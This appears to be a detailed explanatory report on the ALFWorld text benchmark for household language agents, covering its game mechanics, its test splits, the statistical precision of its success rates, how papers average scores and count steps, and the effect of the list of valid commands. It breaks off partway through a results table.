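# ALFWorld as a test of household agents in text and vision: what its scores measure and what they miss

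## What is ALFWorld, and how is a task played?

ALFWorld is a benchmark for computer programs that do household chores. The program gets a room to work in and a goal in English, such as putting a clean cloth in the bathtub. It passes if it brings the room into the required state within a fixed number of moves. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues at the University of Washington, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University introduced the benchmark in *ALFWorld* (2020). Every chore has two forms. In one, the program reads short descriptions of the room and types commands, much as in an old text adventure. In the other, it receives camera images of a simulated 3D room and steers a body through it. The goal, furniture and objects are the same in both.

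The text form has since become a standard test for language agents, programs in which a large language model chooses each move. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, Chen and Chen (2026) call ALFWorld the main benchmark for open models that researchers train to act in an environment, and report that these agents succeed about 90% of the time. How much that number means depends on details of the game that are easy to overlook, including what the agent can read and how much a single command does.

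### The parts it is built from

Shridhar and colleagues took ALFWorld's chores from ALFRED, a dataset that Shridhar and a partly different team published in 2020. ALFRED pairs household tasks in simulated rooms with human-written instructions. Some instructions state only the goal ("put a pan on the dining table"), while others give each step, such as turning around and walking to the microwave. ALFWorld keeps the goals but drops the step-by-step instructions, so the agent has to work out the steps. It also leaves out the ALFRED tasks that require slicing something or carrying it inside a portable container such as a bowl.

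The rooms come from AI2-THOR (or THOR), a 3D simulator that draws the scene and handles the physics. It has 120 rooms, split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each has fixed furniture and a changing set of portable objects. An agent in THOR sees pixels and acts in small movements. It can move ahead, rotate left or right, look up or down, pick up and place objects, open and close things, and switch them on or off.

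Shridhar and colleagues made the text version of ALFWorld with TextWorld, an engine for building and running text games that ALFWorld co-author Marc-Alexandre Côté and others released in 2018. They described each ALFRED scene in a formal language, and TextWorld built an equivalent game from the description. A typed command such as "go to fridge 1" therefore corresponds to the sequence of forward moves and turns that brings the agent to the fridge in the simulator. BUTLER, the agent they trained in the text games and then ran in THOR, relied on this correspondence.

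The text and visual forms come in one software package. According to the README of the *ALFWorld* code (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2021), the text games run on an ordinary processor, while the visual simulator needs a graphics card. The rest of this account covers the text form, since most published scores come from it.

### What passes between agent and game

The program under test is the agent, and the game it plays is the environment. The environment sends the agent an observation, here a sentence or two of text, and the agent replies with an action, here one typed command. Each command counts as one step, even if it achieves nothing.

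One attempt at one task is an episode. It begins with a description of the room and the goal. The episode succeeds when every part of the goal is met, and the game then prints "You won!" It fails if the steps run out first. Shridhar and colleagues stopped episodes after 50 steps in training, and 50 remains the conventional limit. *EVOKE* (2026), a paper on drawing out the world knowledge of language models, counts a game as solved only if the environment reports completion within 50 actions. The prompt in *LifeMem* (2026), however, which tests a way of reusing experience from earlier episodes, gives the model 20 steps.

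The opening description names every receptacle in the room but not what each one contains. A receptacle is anything that can hold an object, such as a drawer, fridge, countertop, armchair or towel holder. The agent has to go to a receptacle, and open it if it is shut, to see what is inside. This makes ALFWorld partially observable, meaning that no single observation gives the full state of the room. *PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts ALFWorld with sliding-tile puzzles, where the player sees the whole board at every move.

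Partial observation also puts a load on memory. After the opening, each observation covers only the result of the last command and the agent's present place. If the agent passed a mug six steps ago, the game will not mention the mug again until the agent goes back. For this reason experimenters usually feed some of the past into the agent's input. Chen and Chen write that input as a bundle of four things:

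x = (g, h, o, M)

Here g is the goal, h is a window of past observations and actions, o is the current observation, and M is a list of the commands that would currently work. The agent maps x to its next command. Studies differ in what they include in x. The agents that Chen and Chen tested see the last two steps, whereas *EVOKE* supplies the full visible history.

### Facts, rules and sentences

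Behind the sentences, the game stores each room as a set of logical facts. Shridhar and colleagues write these in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a notation from the 1990s in which researchers on automated planning state what is true of a small world and how actions change it. Their example is a player standing at a closed microwave with a mug inside:

at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ closed(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

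The symbol ⊗ comes from linear logic. It can be read as "and", with the difference that a rule may use up some of the facts it applies to and put new ones in their place. Opening the microwave is such a rule. It applies here because the player stands at the microwave and the microwave is closed and of the kind that opens. It removes closed(microwave) and adds open(microwave):

at(player, microwave) ⊗ in(mug, microwave) ⊗ open(microwave) ⊗ openable(microwave)

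Nothing else changes, so the mug is still in the microwave. If the agent now takes the mug, another rule removes the fact that the mug is in the microwave and adds the fact that the player holds it. Fast Downward, a general-purpose planning program inside TextWorld, tracks the current set of facts from step to step.

A second component turns facts into English. It picks a sentence template that suits the last command and the current state, then fills in the template's blanks from the facts. When the agent goes to a closed receptacle, the template is "The {receptacle} is closed." When the agent opens a receptacle, the agent sees a list of what is inside or a message that it is empty.

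When the agent types "go to microwave 1", the game prints that the microwave 1 is closed. The state already includes in(mug, microwave), but the text doesn't mention the mug. When the agent types "open microwave 1", the state changes from closed to open, the game applies its opening template, and the mug appears in the text for the first time. The game generates everything the agent reads this way, so the prose is very regular and contains no stray detail, ambiguity or mistakes.

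### The commands

Thirteen commands exist in the current text game, by the table in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a study of how the wording of an agent's tools affects its performance. Eight of them can matter to the outcome:

- go to a receptacle
- open a receptacle
- take an object from a receptacle
- put an object in or on a receptacle
- clean an object with a sinkbasin
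- heat an object with a microwave
- cool an object with a fridge
- use a device, in practice a lamp

No task needs the other five commands, which are close, slice, look, inventory and examine. ALFWorld leaves out ALFRED's slicing tasks, and leaving a drawer open does no harm. Look, inventory and examine only describe the surroundings, what the agent is holding or one item, though an agent may still find these last three useful as reminders.

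A few rules limit the agent's actions. *TRAD* (2024), which gives a language model worked examples one step at a time, lists them in its prompt. The agent can carry only one object at a time, and it must be at a receptacle to put anything there. It can open and close only cabinets, drawers, fridges, safes and microwaves. A receptacle can hold any number of objects.

The commands are high-level. "Go to" takes one step however far away the target is, and the agent cannot get lost or bump into a table. "Heat" stands for several separate actions in the simulator: putting the object in the microwave, switching it on, and taking the object out. In the text game, the agent does not open the microwave door. *O3D* (2023), a method that distils tips for language models from logged episodes, includes the tip to give the heat command directly without opening the microwave.

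Every object and receptacle has a class name and a number, as in "cloth 1" or "drawer 5". Goals mention only the class, so if the goal asks for a cloth, any cloth in the room will do.

#### "Nothing happens."

Shridhar and colleagues' game prints "Nothing happens." whenever a command fails or would leave the state unchanged, without giving a reason. The agent may have misspelt a name. Chen and Chen found that one trained model, after they removed its list of valid commands, typed "go to coffee table 1" where the game has "coffeetable 1". The agent may also have tried something the current state doesn't allow, such as taking an object from a shut drawer. The message can appear even when the agent has done nothing wrong. In one game, Chen and Chen's scripted player stood at a drawer and tried "go to desk 1". The desk and the drawer shared a location, so the player was already there and the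 game replied "Nothing happens." The script moved on without inspecting the desk, which held the CDs it needed, and lost the game.

When a command fails, ALFWorld replies "Nothing happens." and the agent has to infer the reason from its earlier actions. Shridhar and colleagues observed that this is hard for a program that always picks its most probable command, because the reply gives it no new information and it tends to repeat the failing command, adding to the step count each time.

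#### "Put" or "move"

The command for placing an object has two wordings, and this has caused failures. In the 2020 paper, the agent types "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1", with the slash. *StateAct* (2024), which tests agents that write down their own state as they go, reports that the game rejected the natural variants "put cloth 1 in ..." and "put cloth 1 on ...", so it translated both into the accepted form before passing them on. It also reports that the December 2024 release of ALFWorld replaced the command with "move cloth 1 to bathtubbasin 1".

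Both wordings were still in use in September 2026. *LifeMem*'s prompt gives "move" as the only command for placing an object. The prompt in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), an audit of agents trained to predict what their environment will do next, uses "put (object) in/on (receptacle)". An agent that uses the wrong wording for its version can find the object, wash it, carry it to the right place and then get "Nothing happens." at the last command. Five of the six kinds of task end with that command, so a mismatch could make an agent look very incompetent. Before comparing two scores, it is worth checking which version produced each one.

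### The list of admissible actions

TextWorld can use its facts and rules to work out which commands would succeed at a given moment, and it can give the agent this list along with the observation. This is the admissible-action list, the M in Chen and Chen's bundle. In the microwave example, the list includes "open microwave 1" while the door is shut, and "take mug 1 from microwave 1" once the door is open.

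The list of admissible commands can be long. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) works through one decision in a game whose goal is to put a clean butterknife in a drawer. The agent is holding a butterknife it has not yet washed, and it has 42 admissible commands, including "go to drawer 1" and "go to sinkbasin 1". The game would carry out either command, but only going to the sink helps, and nothing in the list marks it as the better choice. The goal doesn't mention a sink either, so the agent has to work out that the sinkbasin is where to clean the knife.

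Shridhar and colleagues first trained their agents to choose from this list, but abandoned the approach because the agents quickly overfitted to the training games and solved no tasks in the simulator. THOR also has no such list, since no text engine runs there to compute it. Filling in command templates with every name in the room produced thousands of candidates per step in some scenes. BUTLER therefore writes its commands one word-piece at a time. This ruled out learning from scratch by trial and error, because the team estimated the chance of randomly producing a valid command ten word-pieces long at about 7 in 10⁴⁴.

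Modern language models write valid English without that struggle, and papers now differ in how they use the list. *EVOKE* shows the model the list but lets it answer in free text, and passes the answer to the game without correcting it. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* runs its agents both with and without the list. The difference matters because the list also reveals part of what the agent would otherwise have to read in the observation.

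### Six kinds of chore

ALFWorld has six task types. Each has two goal templates, with blanks for the name of an object, a receptacle or a lamp, and the game picks one of the two at random. Agents normally get goals made from these templates, but Shridhar and colleagues also tested BUTLER on goals in people's own words, which contain 66 verbs and 189 nouns that the templates lack.

The table gives the templates and the chain of subgoals for each task type. The last column gives the smallest number of commands that can finish the task if the agent already has the object's location, nothing on the way is closed, and the places involved are all different. These counts were derived for this report from the rules of the game; Shridhar and colleagues do not report them.

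| Task type | Goal templates | What the agent must do | Fewest commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | "put a … in …"; "put some … on …" | find the object, take it, go to the target, put it down | 4 |
| Examine in light | "look at … under the …"; "examine the … with the …" | find the object, take it, go to the lamp, switch it on while holding the object | 4 |
| Clean and place | "put a clean … in …"; "clean some … and put it in …" | find, take, go to a sink, wash, go to the target, put down | 6 |
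| Heat and place | "put a hot … in …"; "heat some … and put it in …" | find, take, go to a microwave, heat, go to the target, put down | 6 |
| Cool and place | "put a cool … in …"; "cool some … and put it in …" | find, take, go to a fridge, cool, go to the target, put down | 6 |
| Pick two and place | "put two … in …"; "find two … and put them in …" | find, take, deliver the first object, then do the same with a second | 8 |

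Moving an object from one place to another always takes four commands: go to the object, take it, go to the target, and put it down. Cleaning, heating or cooling the object adds a trip to the appliance and one command there, for a total of six. Moving two objects takes eight commands, even if both lie on the same shelf, because the agent can hold only one at a time. The lamp task also takes four commands, but the last is "use desklamp 1", and the agent keeps holding the object.

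Some games can be won in fewer commands than the table lists. If the cloth is already in the sinkbasin, the player needs no separate trip to the sink, and five commands are enough. On the project's web page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues show a complete game in which the agent must examine an alarm clock with the desk lamp. The player uses four commands: it goes to the desk, takes alarmclock 2, goes to sidetable 2 and switches on the lamp there. Alarmclock 1 was already next to the lamp, so by the rules of the game the player could have finished in three commands by going to the side table, taking that clock and using the lamp.

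Each closed receptacle the agent must open adds one command. Taking a knife from one closed drawer, cleaning it and putting it in another closed drawer takes eight commands instead of six. When every location is known, the longest case is a pick-two task in which the objects sit in separate closed receptacles and the target is also closed. It takes eleven commands, provided the agent leaves the target open after the first object.

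The minimum number of commands needed to finish a game averages about 5.6 across the 274 games in the benchmark's two test sets, based on the mix of task types that *EVOKE* lists. The usual limit is 50, and the extra commands are mostly room for searching.

The goal templates differ in how much of the required sequence of steps they state. "Heat some egg and put it in ..." names the operation and the destination in the right order. "Put a hot egg in ..." describes only the end state, so the agent has to infer that the egg is probably not hot yet, that a microwave would heat it, and that the microwave comes before the destination. Human readers infer this without noticing. Yang and colleagues give their butterknife game as an example of a model failing to do so and carrying the unwashed knife straight to the drawer.

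### One episode, command by command

The appendix to the 2020 paper prints three games in full. One takes place in a bathroom, and the goal is to put a clean cloth in the bathtubbasin.

The opening description lists 17 receptacles: six drawers, two sinkbasins, a countertop, a toilet, a garbage can, the bathtubbasin and holders for towels and paper. It doesn't mention a cloth, so the agent must guess where to look for one.

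The agent guesses which drawer holds the cloth, enters "go to drawer 5" and finds it closed. It enters "open drawer 5" and sees a candle inside. It then enters "close drawer 5", which the game does not require. After three steps, the agent has learned that one of the six drawers has no cloth in it.

The fourth command is "go to countertop 1". The countertop is an open surface, so the reply lists its contents at once: two cloths, a soap bottle and another candle. Either cloth would work, and the agent picks one up with "take cloth 1 from countertop 1".

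The goal requires a clean cloth, and the game records the cloth as clean only after the agent uses the clean command at a sink, however the cloth might look to a person. The sixth command is "go to sinkbasin 1", which is empty, and the seventh is "clean cloth 1 with sinkbasin 1". If the agent had skipped both and gone straight to the tub, the game would have accepted the cloth there but not ended. The agent would then have had to notice that no victory message came, pick the cloth up again and take it to the sink.

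The last two commands are "go to bathtubbasin 1" and "put cloth 1 in/on bathtubbasin 1". The game then prints "You won!"

Of these nine commands, three involved the drawer and didn't advance the task. The other six are the minimum for a cleaning task, so the agent used no unnecessary commands once it reached the countertop. The commands in the other two games in the appendix can be divided the same way. In one, the agent has to put two remote controls in an armchair in a living room. It needs ten commands, eight for the task and two for visits to a dresser and a side table that had no remote control on them. The other, the alarm clock game, takes four commands and has no failed search.

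In all three games, then, the chore itself takes as many commands as the table predicts, and the number of additional commands depends on where the agent looks. In the living room, looking into everything could take 53 commands, which is more than the whole episode allows. The opening description there lists 31 receptacles, of which 21 are drawers, one is a cabinet and nine are open. A drawer or cabinet that starts shut takes two commands to inspect, one to go there and one to open it, while an open receptacle takes one. The player in the printed game tried a side table first, found a remote control there, and later found the other on the sofa without opening any drawers.

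## What do the seen and unseen test sets measure?

An ALFWorld agent has to search for what it needs, so it helps to have trained in the same room. Shridhar and colleagues therefore made two test sets. The "seen" set has 140 tasks in rooms that also appear in the 3,553 training tasks, and the "unseen" set has 134 tasks in rooms that do not.

| Task type | Training tasks | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks | Worth of one unseen game within its type |
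|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 790 | 35 | 24 | 4.2 points |
| Examine in light | 308 | 13 | 18 | 5.6 points |
| Clean and place | 650 | 27 | 31 | 3.2 points |
| Heat and place | 459 | 16 | 23 | 4.3 points |
| Cool and place | 533 | 25 | 21 | 4.8 points |
| Pick two and place | 813 | 24 | 17 | 5.9 points |
| All | 3,553 | 140 | 134 | 0.7 points |

The training, seen and unseen sets contain different proportions of each task type. Pick-two tasks make up 23% of the training set, 17% of the seen set and 13% of the unseen set. Scores on the two test sets can therefore differ even if new rooms are no harder for an agent. An agent that solved half of the pick-two games and all of the others would score 91.4% on the seen set and 93.7% on the unseen set.

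### Familiar rooms and new rooms

A seen task matches some training task in its type, object, target receptacle and room, but the objects differ in location, number and appearance. In Shridhar and colleagues' example, an agent that trained with three red pencils in a drawer is tested with two blue pencils on a shelf. An agent that has memorised the room knows which drawers exist, but a memorised list of commands would send it to the wrong place, so the seen set is a real but mild test. When the team cut the number of training games, BUTLER quickly reached high training scores and then scored zero in evaluation.

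An unseen task takes place in a new room, with different receptacles and a different layout. The goal may or may not pair an object with a receptacle in a combination the agent has met before. In one filmed game, BUTLER had to put a watch in a safe, a pairing it had never had as a goal.

For an agent that plays in text, a new room is mainly a new list of names in the opening description. Shridhar and colleagues kept this list in BUTLER's input throughout some runs and left it out of others. The list helped BUTLER write receptacle names correctly in unseen rooms but seemed unnecessary in seen rooms, probably because BUTLER had memorized the furniture. An agent with a camera also sees apples change colour and cabinets change texture from room to room. In the text game, red and green apples are both "apple", so unseen rooms are an easier test in text than in the simulator.

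The six task types, the goal templates and the commands stay the same in the new rooms. The objects are also familiar. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* that ALFRED introduces no new object categories at test time.

Some later descriptions make the unseen set sound harder than this. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (Zhen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes unseen tasks in both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, a text benchmark of school science experiments, as having a "novel mechanism or object". The phrase suits ScienceWorld better. In one ScienceWorld episode from the paper, the agent has to boil water, finds that the stove is broken and heads for a foundry with the pot. ALFWorld has no such surprises, and a microwave heats things in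 every kitchen. The paper's agent, built on the open model Llama-3-8B, solved 97.8% of the unseen ALFWorld games but averaged 77.8 points out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

The unseen set tests whether an agent can do a familiar kind of chore among familiar kinds of furniture in an unfamiliar arrangement. It doesn't test new kinds of chore, new objects, changed rules or goals in people's own words.

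The labels also refer only to ALFWorld's own training tasks. For a language model that has never trained on ALFWorld and works from a prompt alone, both sets are equally new, so a gap between its scores on them is little evidence about generalization. Zhen and colleagues quote earlier results in which a 2023 version of GPT-4, used this way, scored about 67% on seen games and 65% on unseen ones.

Agents that do train on ALFWorld can score almost the same on the seen set but differ on the unseen set. *EVOKE* trained one copy of the small open model Qwen2.5-3B to imitate good commands and another, on the same situations, to rank good commands above tempting bad ones. On seen games, the first copy scored 91.4% and the second 92.1%. On unseen games, the first scored 84.3% and the second 91.8%, a difference of about ten games.

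### Higher scores in new rooms than in training

As one would expect, BUTLER mostly did best on its training tasks and worst in new rooms, but heat and cool tasks were exceptions. After separate training on each type, it solved 60% of heat tasks in training and 74% of the unseen ones. It solved 46% of cool tasks in training and 100% (all 21 games) in rooms it had never seen.

Part of the explanation is that Shridhar and colleagues measured the training and test scores differently. In the test games, when a command failed, BUTLER tried its next most probable commands until one succeeded. They left these retries out of the training scores to save time. They also ran the test games without retries, which allows a fairer comparison. The heat score in unseen rooms then falls to 70% and the cool score to 76%, both still above the training scores.

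Chance could account for the rest of the heat result, where the surplus is only about two games out of 23. It is a poor explanation for cool tasks, because an agent with a true success rate of 46% would win 16 or more of 21 games only about once in 200 tries. The choice of runs doesn't explain the surplus either. The team trained several copies of BUTLER and reported the one with the best *training* score, which should have made training look better than the test.

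The remaining explanation, that the unseen kitchens are easier than the average training kitchen, seems the most likely. Heating and cooling tasks both need a kitchen. THOR has only 120 rooms, so some of the 134 unseen games must share a room, and one kitchen with few places to search could raise the score on many games. A single fixed search order can solve every unseen game, which also fits this explanation. However, BUTLER's score on clean tasks, many of which also belong in kitchens, fell from 37% in training to 26% in unseen rooms without retries. Whatever the cause, a small drop from seen to unseen, or none, may reflect easy rooms as much as good generalization.

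### How precise a score on 134 games can be

Suppose an agent solves 90% of the unseen games. If we treat these games as a random sample from a large supply of similar ones, the usual formula for a 95% interval around a success rate *p* measured on *n* games is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For an agent that scores 90% on the 134 unseen tasks, the standard error is 2.6 points and the 95% margin of error is 5.1 points, so its underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 95%. The margin for the seen set is almost the same. Weaker agents have wider margins, reaching 8.5 points at a score of 50%.

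Even this is somewhat optimistic, because the formula assumes that each game is an independent draw. Games in the same room share furniture, so an agent that handles one room badly may fail several of them together.

The simple formula doesn't work well for scores near 100%. Zhen and colleagues' 97.8% is 131 games out of 134, and the formula would put the upper end of its interval above 100%. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for such cases, runs from 93.6% to 99.2%. Even a perfect score would be compatible with an agent that fails about one game in 50. The set is too small to distinguish between the best current agents.

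Scores for single task types are much less precise. Zhen and colleagues' agent lost only three unseen games, all pick-two tasks, so it scored 14 out of 17 (82.4%) on that type. Pick-two tasks may well be a weakness, but with only 17 games the 95% Wilson interval runs from 59% to 94%.

If two agents each score around 90% on separate samples of 134 games, a difference of less than about seven points could easily be noise. Testing both agents on the same games can reveal smaller differences, because only the games that one agent solves and the other fails affect the comparison. Suppose one agent solves 125 games and the other 119. If the better agent won all six games on which they differed, equally good agents would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. If they differed on 18 games and split them twelve to six, a split at least that uneven would occur about 24% of the time. Both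 cases have the same success rates, so a reader needs the game-by-game results to tell them apart.

Published scores often come with a plus-or-minus figure that doesn't account for the choice of games. *ECOS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that learn from their own written advice, reports 85.8 ± 1.8 for a 3B model on the unseen set. The 1.8 is the spread across three runs of the same trained model on the 134 games, with different random choices each time. It leaves out how much the score would change with another set of rooms or another training run. The formula above gives a margin of about six points for the choice of games alone.

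### Averages over games and over task types

Authors combine the six task types into one number in two ways. They can divide all the games won by all the games played, which gives every game equal weight. Or they can work out a success rate for each type and take the plain average of the six, as Zhang and colleagues do:

average over types = (100/6) × Σ (k/n)

where k is the number of games won in a type, n is the number played, and the sum runs over the six types. Papers often call the average over games "micro" and the average over types "macro".

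The success rate over all 134 unseen games can differ from the average over the six task types because the types have different numbers of games. An agent that fails all 31 clean tasks and solves everything else wins 103 games, or 76.9%, but averages 83.3% over types. If it instead fails only the 17 pick-two tasks, it wins 87.3% of games and still averages 83.3% over types. In the average over types, one pick-two game counts 1.8 times as much as one clean game.

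Averaging over games or over types gives nearly the same score for agents that do about equally well on every type. The *EVOKE* agent from above, for example, scores 91.8% over games and 91.1% over types. The choice matters more for uneven agents, and published tables have mixed the two averages. Several papers reprint a result for Qwen2.5-3B trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. Its scores on the six types range from 47.4% on pick-two to 96.2% on clean tasks. *EVOKE* gives the average as 70.7%, while *ECOS* lists the same six scores, copied from an earlier paper, with an average of 75.0%.

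The lower figure is the plain average of the six percentages. The higher one fits an average over games, but not over the 140 games of the seen set. The six percentages match 31 wins out of 34, 5 of 8, 25 of 26, 13 of 21, 13 of 20 and 9 of 19, which add up to 96 wins in 128 games, or exactly 75%. The seen set has only 16 heat tasks, so a sample with 21 must have repeated some games or taken them from elsewhere. Another agent in the same table, trained with written tips in its prompt, has scores that fit a different 128 games, with 17 heat tasks and 27 cool tasks. If this reconstruction is right, the agents in neighbouring rows did not play the same games. Zhang and colleagues note that they left the copied averages as originally calculated. Their own agent's 90.5% is an average over task types, so the comparable figure for GRPO is 70.7%, and the improvement is larger than the table suggests.

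### Both test sets are public

According to Kim and colleagues, ALFRED's validation sets are public, but its two test sets are not. The rooms in the unseen test set differ from both the training rooms and the validation rooms. Researchers send their agent's actions to a server, which returns a score and accepts one submission a week from each account. This limit keeps people from tuning their agents to the test.

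Kim and colleagues built a camera-based agent and improved it step by step, using its results in the unseen validation rooms to decide which changes to keep. Its success rate there was 13.8%, ahead of a rival agent's 12.55%. On the hidden unseen test, it scored 8.57% and the rival 15.43%. Success rates were very low in 2022, and the team's own retraining runs varied by about three points, so noise may explain the narrow lead on the validation set. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the seven-point deficit on the test. The team suggests that it had fitted its design to the particular rooms in the validation set.

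ALFWorld has no hidden test set. Shridhar and colleagues call its seen and unseen sets validation sets, and anyone can run an agent on the 134 unseen games, change the agent and run it again.

The original results show some of this selection. For the paper's main results, Shridhar and colleagues trained BUTLER with eight random seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices, and kept the run that scored best on the evaluation games, choosing separately for the seen and unseen sets. In the comparison with training scores described earlier, they chose by training score. On the unseen pick-two games, the run chosen by evaluation score solved 65%, and the run chosen by training score solved 24%. On clean tasks they solved 74% and 39%, but on cool tasks the run chosen by evaluation score did worse, solving 91% against 100%. The two groups of runs may also have differed in length, so selection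 need not explain the whole gap.

Luck could explain much of the gap between the best agent's score and the average. If eight agents each had an even chance of winning any game, they would average 50% on 17 pick-two games, but the best of the eight would typically score about 67%.

Researchers can still choose to hold back the unseen games. Zhang and colleagues used them only for the final evaluation, and they tested the model from the end of training rather than picking the best intermediate version. This is good practice, but it depends on each team's discipline, and readers can't verify it.

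### Other counts and redrawn splits

Papers that use ALFWorld do not always use these exact sets. Zhen and colleagues list 3,211 training tasks, 342 fewer than the original, alongside the usual 140 seen and 134 unseen test tasks. The difference probably matters little when comparing test scores, but their agents may have learned from less data than others.

A change to the test set is more serious. *ACCORD* (Jiang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which adds a checking step before an agent changes anything in its environment, evaluates on 109 tasks and calls them the standard unseen split, but the original split has 134. The method raised success from 80.7% to 88.1%, or from 88 tasks to 96. Depending on how the agent would have done on the 25 missing tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 71.6% to 90.3%. The comparison within the paper still holds because both agents faced the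 same 109 tasks, but the 88.1% is not comparable with scores on all 134.

Other teams use "seen" and "unseen" differently. In *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) follow an earlier benchmark for agents that learn continually. They treat four of the six task types and three of the four room types as seen, and the remaining two task types and one room type as unseen. An agent may therefore face a task type it has never trained on, which the original unseen set never requires. A small language model that they fine-tuned on the seen part scored 51.8% there and 39.6% on the unseen part.

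*NeSyPr* (Choi, Kim and Woo, 2025) builds planning knowledge into small language models, using only 549 tasks for training and 1,509 seen and 1,369 unseen tasks for testing. The seen tasks share goals with the training tasks but move the objects around, while the unseen tasks are entirely new. These test sets are about ten times the usual size, which shrinks the margin of error on a 90% score from five points to 1.6. The agent also receives its observations as symbols instead of sentences, so a score on these unseen tasks measures something different from a score on the original 134 unseen tasks, even though both would be reported as success on unseen ALFWorld tasks.

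## How are success rates and step counts computed, and when can two scores be compared?

An ALFWorld score begins with a yes or no for each game. If the agent meets every part of the goal within the step limit, the environment ends the episode and records a success. The agent doesn't have to declare that it has finished, and no person or language model judges its work. The success rate is the share of games won:

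success rate = 100 × games won / games played

The result of each game is all or nothing. If the goal is to put a clean cloth in the bathtub, an agent that washes the cloth but runs out of steps on the way to the tub fails, just like one that never finds a cloth.

### Partial credit

ALFRED also has a partial measure, the goal-condition success rate, which splits a goal into conditions and counts how many the agent met. Shridhar and colleagues explain it with the task "put a hot potato on the countertop", which has three conditions:

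- the agent heats some object
- the agent puts a potato on the countertop
- the agent heats a potato and puts it on the countertop

An agent that puts a cold potato on the countertop meets one condition and scores 1/3. If it heats a mug first, it scores 2/3, even though the potato is still cold.

Shridhar and colleagues report this measure for runs in the 3D simulator, where full success was rare. It can distinguish agents that have the same success rate. On lamp tasks in new rooms, BUTLER and a copy trained only on recorded demonstrations both had 0% success, but BUTLER met 15% of the goal conditions and the copy met 6%. On pick-and-place tasks the two measures always give the same score, presumably because such a task has only one condition. The papers on the text game discussed below report only full success, so their scores don't show how close failed attempts came to the goal.

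### Average steps

Many papers also report how many steps an agent takes on average, and this number depends heavily on how they treat failed games. Suppose agent A solves 90% of games in 10 steps each, and agent B solves 60% of games in 8 steps each. If we average over successes only, B looks faster. If we count each failed game at the 50-step limit, the average is

average steps = p × s + (1 − p) × L

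where p is the success rate, s is the average number of steps in the games won, and L is the step limit. Agent A then averages 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 14 steps, and agent B averages 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 50 = 24.8.

Both averages can mislead. An agent that wins only the easy games, where the object is in the first place it looks, will have a low average over successes. The average over all games mostly reflects the success rate and depends on the step limit. With a limit of 30, the same two agents would average 12 and 16.8 steps, so the gap would fall from 10.8 steps to 4.8.

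When a paper gives the success rate and the limit, a reader can rearrange the formula to estimate s, the average number of actions in won games. In *Better Than Your Teacher*, Choudhury and Sodhi (2024) trained the open model Llama3-8B on corrections from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see where the objects were while teaching. The trained model solved 91.8% of the unseen games and averaged 11.3 actions. GPT-4o, playing without the extra information, solved 65.7% and averaged 20.2. The limit was 30 actions, and the paper evidently counts failures at 30, because the untrained Llama3-8B won one game in 134 and averaged 29.8 actions. By the formula, the trained model needed about 9.6 actions in the games it won and GPT-4o about 15.1. The trained model was therefore quicker by about 5.5 actions in won games, compared with 8.9 in the reported averages.

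For some agents, almost the whole difference in average steps disappears when only games won are counted. *EVOKE* reports averages of 11.4 steps for its main agent and 15.0 for the copy trained by imitation. If failures count as 50 steps, the averages are roughly 8.0 and 8.5 steps per game won, so the main agent's advantage comes mostly from losing fewer games. *EVOKE* also compares its agents on the 70 unseen games that all five versions solved, and the main agent still took the fewest actions. Comparing agents on games they all solved is the fairest test of speed, though it leaves out games hard enough that at least one agent failed.

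The same effect appears in training curves. In *My FAULT*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained agents that diagnose their own mistakes and lose reward for the steps where they made them. By the end of training, these agents averaged 12.0 steps per episode, against about 22 for an agent trained with the standard method GRPO. The researchers attribute the difference partly to fewer failures, since failed episodes run to the 30-step limit, and partly to the agents spending fewer steps re-searching places.

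### The step limit

Step limits vary between papers. Shalev, Ding and Jamnik (2026), in *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience*, stop an episode after 25 steps. Zhu and colleagues allow 30, as do Choudhury and Sodhi, and *EVOKE* allows 50.

If an agent plays the same way under any step limit, a longer limit can only add wins, and how many it adds depends on the agent. *EVOKE*'s main agent solved 91.0% of unseen games within 20 steps and 91.8% within 50, a difference of about one game. Another copy, trained for just as long but only on the original goals, solved at most 80.6% within 20 steps and 85.9% within 50. The main agent's lead shrank from at least ten points at step 20 to about six at step 50, so a different limit would have changed the size of the improvement as well as the scores.

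### With and without the list of commands

The admissible-action list can matter far more than the step limit. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* tested Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, once with the list in the prompt and once with only the general forms of actions, such as "go to (receptacle)". The model had 30 steps per episode and attempted each game 64 times, with random variation in its choices. The scores are consistent with testing on all 274 games in the seen and unseen sets.

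The audit also tested five versions of the model that had been trained only to predict the game's next reply, not to win games. Three were trained with GRPO, one rewarded for matching the true reply, one for matching a reply from some other moment, and one by coin flip. The other two learned to imitate the predictions of a fixed copy of the model, which saw the true reply in one case and a wrong reply in the other.

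In the table, "one attempt" is the share of all attempts that succeeded, and "64 attempts" is the share of games the model solved at least once.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | List shown, one attempt | List shown, 64 attempts | No list, one attempt | No list, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.48% | 56.20% | 0.02% | 1.09% |
| Reward for the true reply | 37.30% | 83.94% | 8.95% | 52.92% |
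| Reward for a wrong reply | 34.55% | 83.21% | 14.52% | 70.80% |
| Reward by coin flip | 30.41% | 87.23% | 14.34% | 74.09% |
| Imitation, true reply shown | 29.29% | 72.99% | 4.77% | 44.89% |
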